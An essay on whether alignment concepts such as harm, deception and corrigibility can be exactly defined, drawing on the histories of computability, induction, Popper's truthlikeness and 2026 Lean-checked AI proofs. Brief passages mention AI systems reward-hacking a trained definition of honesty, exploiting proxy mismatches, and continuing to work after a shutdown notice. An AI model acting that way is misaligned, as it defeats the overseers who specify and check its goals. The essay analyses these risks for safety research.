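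This is a good reason to consider how badly each patient was harmed, not just how many were. It is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues' definition, which weighs each loss by its size. If we keep one default action throughout, their method gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking of treatments can't be circular.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility compared with standard care. A randomized trial can measure this, so the definition avoids both the unobservable comparisons and the disputes about actual causes. People still have to agree on the utilities, and different utilities can reverse the ranking of the three tuberculosis treatments. The definition also gives a hospital no reason to prefer the one of Richens and colleagues' two treatments that never kills anyone, since 80% of patients survive with each.

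## How much the historical cases can tell us about alignment

The disagreements about harm may mean that researchers haven't found the right definition yet, just as nobody had found one for computability by 1930. Or they may mean that no right definition exists. Which of these we should expect depends partly on whether computability, probability, information and causation are good precedents for harm.

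Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the reasons people give for foundational research on agents, the kind that MIRI championed. They found four:

- Incidental utility: the research teaches us something useful for safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail.
- Deconfusion: we have no hope of aligning advanced AI while we are this confused about agency, and becoming less confused would help even without an exact theory.
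- Precise specification: with an exact enough theory of rational agency, we could build at least one advanced AI system that we understand.
- Prediction: with an even better theory, we could predict roughly what any AI system would do, including systems built by methods we don't understand.

The historical cases appear mainly in arguments for deconfusion. Theories of infinity and electromagnetism cleared up earlier confusions, and perhaps a theory of agency will too. Supporters compare aligning AI without such a theory to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

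Precise specification and prediction need more than this. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still works when two or more levels of abstraction are built on it. Turing's definition meets that standard, since computer scientists built the theory of feasible computation on it and cryptographers built protocols on that theory. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects theories of agency to remain too imprecise for this, and Paul Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may be messy. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception gives Shah's view some support, because it is based on a definition of agency that leads to a doubtful conclusion about frozen networks, and the definition of deception has the same problem.

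Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected that even an exact theory might be useless in practice, as Solomonoff induction seems to have been for real AI systems. Information theory partly answers this objection. Shannon proved that good codes exist without saying how to build practical ones, but his theorem was still valuable because it let engineers calculate how much better their codes could get. They didn't find codes that came close to his limit until the 1990s, more than forty years after his proof, and alignment researchers may not have that long.

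The comparison with computation is also attractive because computation doesn't depend on what a computer is made of, and Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) treats agency as similar. Nobody can work out the laws of physics by thought alone, but Altair thinks ordinary life and intensive discussion with other researchers provide enough evidence about agents. Turing was in roughly this position, because he relied on facts about clerks that any reader could check. The argument is weaker for neural networks, since nearly all our experience of agents is of people and animals.

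### Two definitions that failed

Computability, probability, information and causation are famous cases partly because people succeeded, at least to some extent, in defining them. So we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

Carnap, who wrote the rules for explication, spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on one explication of his own, an exact definition of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* supplement uses an example with four objects, each of which has or lacks some property. Suppose they are balls that may be black. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible descriptions of them. If we give all 16 the same probability, we can never learn from experience, because after two black balls the third still has a probability of 1/2 of being black.

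Carnap required instead that two descriptions have the same probability if they differ only in which ball is which. This sorts the 16 descriptions into five groups by the number of black balls, from zero to four. The measure he selected at the end of his 1950 book gives each group a probability of 1/5 and divides that equally among its members. The probability that the first two balls are black is then 1/5 + 2/20 + 1/30 = 1/3, and the probability that the first three are black is 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4. So after two black balls, the third is black with probability (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, which seems sensible.

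General laws pose a problem. If there are N balls and we have seen n of them, all black, the probability that every ball is black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For any fixed n, this approaches 0 as N grows. So in an infinite world, "all ravens are black" has probability 0 however many black ravens we have seen, although a physicist might well want to give a proposed law a positive probability. Carnap's answer was to consider only the next case. After 1,000 black ravens, the next one is black with probability 1,001/1,002.

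Jaakko Hintikka and others later found measures that avoid the zero. But Carnap's requirements never singled out one measure, and in 1952 he described a continuum of methods that give the third ball different probabilities between 1/2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* states that there is no comprehensive theory of sound induction and no serious prospect of one.

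Karl Popper's definition of closeness to the truth failed more completely. Popper wanted to be able to say, for example, that Einstein's theory of gravity may be false but is still closer to the truth than Newton's. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson 2016) quotes his aim of speaking "without fear of talking nonsense" about better and worse approximations to the truth. MIRI later described deconfusion in almost the same words.

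Under Karl Popper's 1960 definition of closeness to the truth, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, B implies every falsehood that A implies, and the two theories differ in the truths or falsehoods they imply. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý published proofs that, under this plausible-sounding definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory.

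*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) presents the proof, which is short enough to follow with an example. The Sun has eight planets. According to theory A it has nine, and according to theory B it has twenty. A implies the truth "there are fewer than fifteen", which B doesn't. But both imply the falsehood "there are more than eight", and combining this with A's extra truth gives "there are more than eight and fewer than fifteen", a falsehood that A implies and B doesn't.

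A also can't rank above B by implying fewer falsehoods. B implies the falsehood "there are at least fifteen", which A doesn't. But then B also implies "if there are more than eight, there are at least fifteen". Logic counts this as true because there aren't more than eight, so B implies a truth that A doesn't. The same two arguments apply to any pair of false theories.

Popper's definition was exact, simple and plausible, but it could not do the one job he had designed it for, and nobody published the proof for fourteen years. Given failures like these, we can't infer from four successes that the odds are good for "agency" or "corrigibility". The failures do support using the historical tests, though, because both definitions fail the case test, one on general laws and the other on every pair of false theories.

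### Less time and more pressure

Probability had more than two centuries of mathematical use before Kolmogorov published his axioms, while "corrigibility" has had its technical meaning only since about 2015. This difference matters less than it seems to, since Turing answered Hilbert's question eight years after Hilbert and Ackermann posed it, and Shannon's paper came twenty years after Hartley's. Long use does provide cases on which people agree. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about deception and harm for centuries, so researchers who define those words have plenty of cases to work with. They have few for corrigibility, which is one reason it is hard to say whether a model that keeps working after a shutdown notice has disobeyed anyone.

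The more serious difference is that alignment has a deadline, whereas Kolmogorov could have taken another thirty years without terrible consequences. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi doubted that anyone could finish formalizing the relevant philosophy before neural networks reached human-level intelligence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute had never meant to formalize all of philosophy, but he agreed that time was short and gave this as the main reason MIRI had started to diversify its research.

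Alignment definitions also have to withstand optimization, which Turing's definition never faced. Nobody trained a machine to find things that counted as computable by his definition but not by the informal concept. But developers may well train AI systems to meet a definition of honesty, which would then be open to reward hacking like any other proxy. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) illustrates the problem with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made lumps of steel.

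John Wentworth replies that some definitions hold up under this pressure. Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that a device's stray radio signal reveals nothing about the data inside it. Zero correlation between the signal and the data isn't enough. If the data is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is the square of the data, the correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the data exactly. A better standard is zero mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much one signal reduces our uncertainty about another. In this example it is 0.918 bits, so the device fails. If it were zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, could learn anything about the data from the radio signal.

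Cryptography is therefore a historical case where opponents did attack a definition. It also shows that a definition that holds up against one threat can fail against another. Shannon's entropy works for compressing messages but badly overstates the safety of a common password. A device with zero mutual information between its data and its radio signal may still leak the data through its power supply.

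If a proxy is never more than ε away from the true value, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the former by at most ε and underrate the latter by at most ε. The main danger is a proxy that is accurate on ordinary cases but far off elsewhere, like average speed in the traffic simulation, because optimization can lead a system to those other cases. A good record on familiar examples is therefore weaker evidence for an alignment definition than it was for Turing's. Researchers also need to look for the examples that a system would find if it gained from the mismatch between the proxy and the true value.

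### Whether to formalize early

In several of the standard historical examples, people made substantial progress without exact definitions. Archimedes and Faraday did, and so did Darwin, who explained where humans and animals came from without using equations. Rice and Manheim include that question in their list of confusions that science cleared up. MIRI's 2018 research update adds an example from its own field. In 1998, conversations about the risks of AI tended to go in circles, while twenty years later a 14-year-old could skip most of that by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book written mostly in ordinary prose. Shimi thinks most of the big insights in alignment came from informal reasoning.

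Wentworth accepts that people can succeed without the mathematics. Competition and reputation got factories to make good nails long before economists had rigorous models of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people had also trusted the Vigenère cipher, which repeats a short key, and Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. Without a theory, it was hard to see that repeating the key made the cipher insecure. Wentworth expects that when alignment fails, the results will also look good at first.

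The historical cases therefore don't settle when to formalize. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Shimi, who trained as a theoretical computer scientist, warned against rushing to an ad hoc formula and then studying the formula instead of the idea, as he had done with goal-directedness. He also thought that mathematicians bring the wrong standards, because they prize elegance and generality, and a definition that drops a crucial detail is worse even if it is elegant. By contrast, he advised philosophers and social scientists to try more mathematical models.

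Others in these discussions argued that someone who really understands a concept should be able to formalize it with little extra effort, so failing to do so is a warning sign. On this view, even a definition with no practical use is worth writing down because writing it tests understanding, much as trying to code a procedure shows programmers whether they understand it. Shimi largely agreed about complete understanding, but replied that people can use a concept such as deception productively long before they understand it completely.

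These positions are compatible if we treat an early definition as a check on our understanding, not as the new subject of study. Halpern and Pearl's first definition of an actual cause was wrong about the case of the prisoner and the loaded gun, but it was exact enough for someone to show this within two years. As a safeguard, Wentworth suggested in a comment on Shimi's essay that researchers formalize a concept for one use at a time, try at least three uses that are as different as possible, and only then look for a single definition. For deception, the uses might be scoring a model's honesty, deciding whether to rely on its safety reports, and assigning legal blame. A definition written only for scoring might leave out deception by silence, which matters a great deal for the safety reports.

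### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

In 2026, proofs became much easier to produce. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI system in October, and about 45% of them came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean can establish that a proof proves a formal statement, but a person still has to check whether that statement matches the one in the paper.

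Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the informal one it is meant to capture. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking version in Lean extends the claim to all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only an attempted proof.

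Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the informal and formal versions in OpenAI's release differ in subtle or significant ways. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people need to verify whether the translations are faithful.

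Sometimes checking the statement is itself a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. By far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because if a definition had left out one of the groups, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false.

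We can't expect proof attempts to reveal mistakes in the definition of a safety property in the same way. A mistake in the list of groups would probably make the theorem impossible to prove, but leaving misleading truths out of a definition of deception makes it easier to prove that a system never deceives. So a successful proof isn't evidence that the definition is right, and an unexpectedly easy proof might be a reason to doubt the definition.

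This limits how much formal methods can do for the oversight of AI. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues optimistically that if mathematics can express most of what we care about, even love, many oversight problems reduce to whether we are asking the right question. That may be true, but choosing the right question is the task for which Turing needed his analysis of the clerk. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* expresses the most hope for automating work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and proposes using that work to help automate conceptual research. Choosing a definition is mostly conceptual work.

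Formalizing an idea is also less likely to convey it to other people when AI can easily produce the formal proof. Maxwell's equations helped other physicists because they were short and people could reason with them. Claude took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long, and Avigad and colleagues expect it to have little lasting value. They make a similar point about OpenAI's solution to a famous problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean version leaves little doubt that the solution is correct, but the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. They value formalization for what people can do with the result, and note that mathematicians who formalize by hand often improve their concepts as they work.

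AI systems could still make definitions much easier to test. Miller and Tichý's argument fits into two short paragraphs and needs only elementary logic. If Popper had had such a system in 1960, he could have asked it to find two false theories that his definition ranked, and it would probably have proved that none existed. Alignment researchers can now ask an AI system this kind of question about a new definition on the day they write it, provided they can say which answers would be unacceptable.
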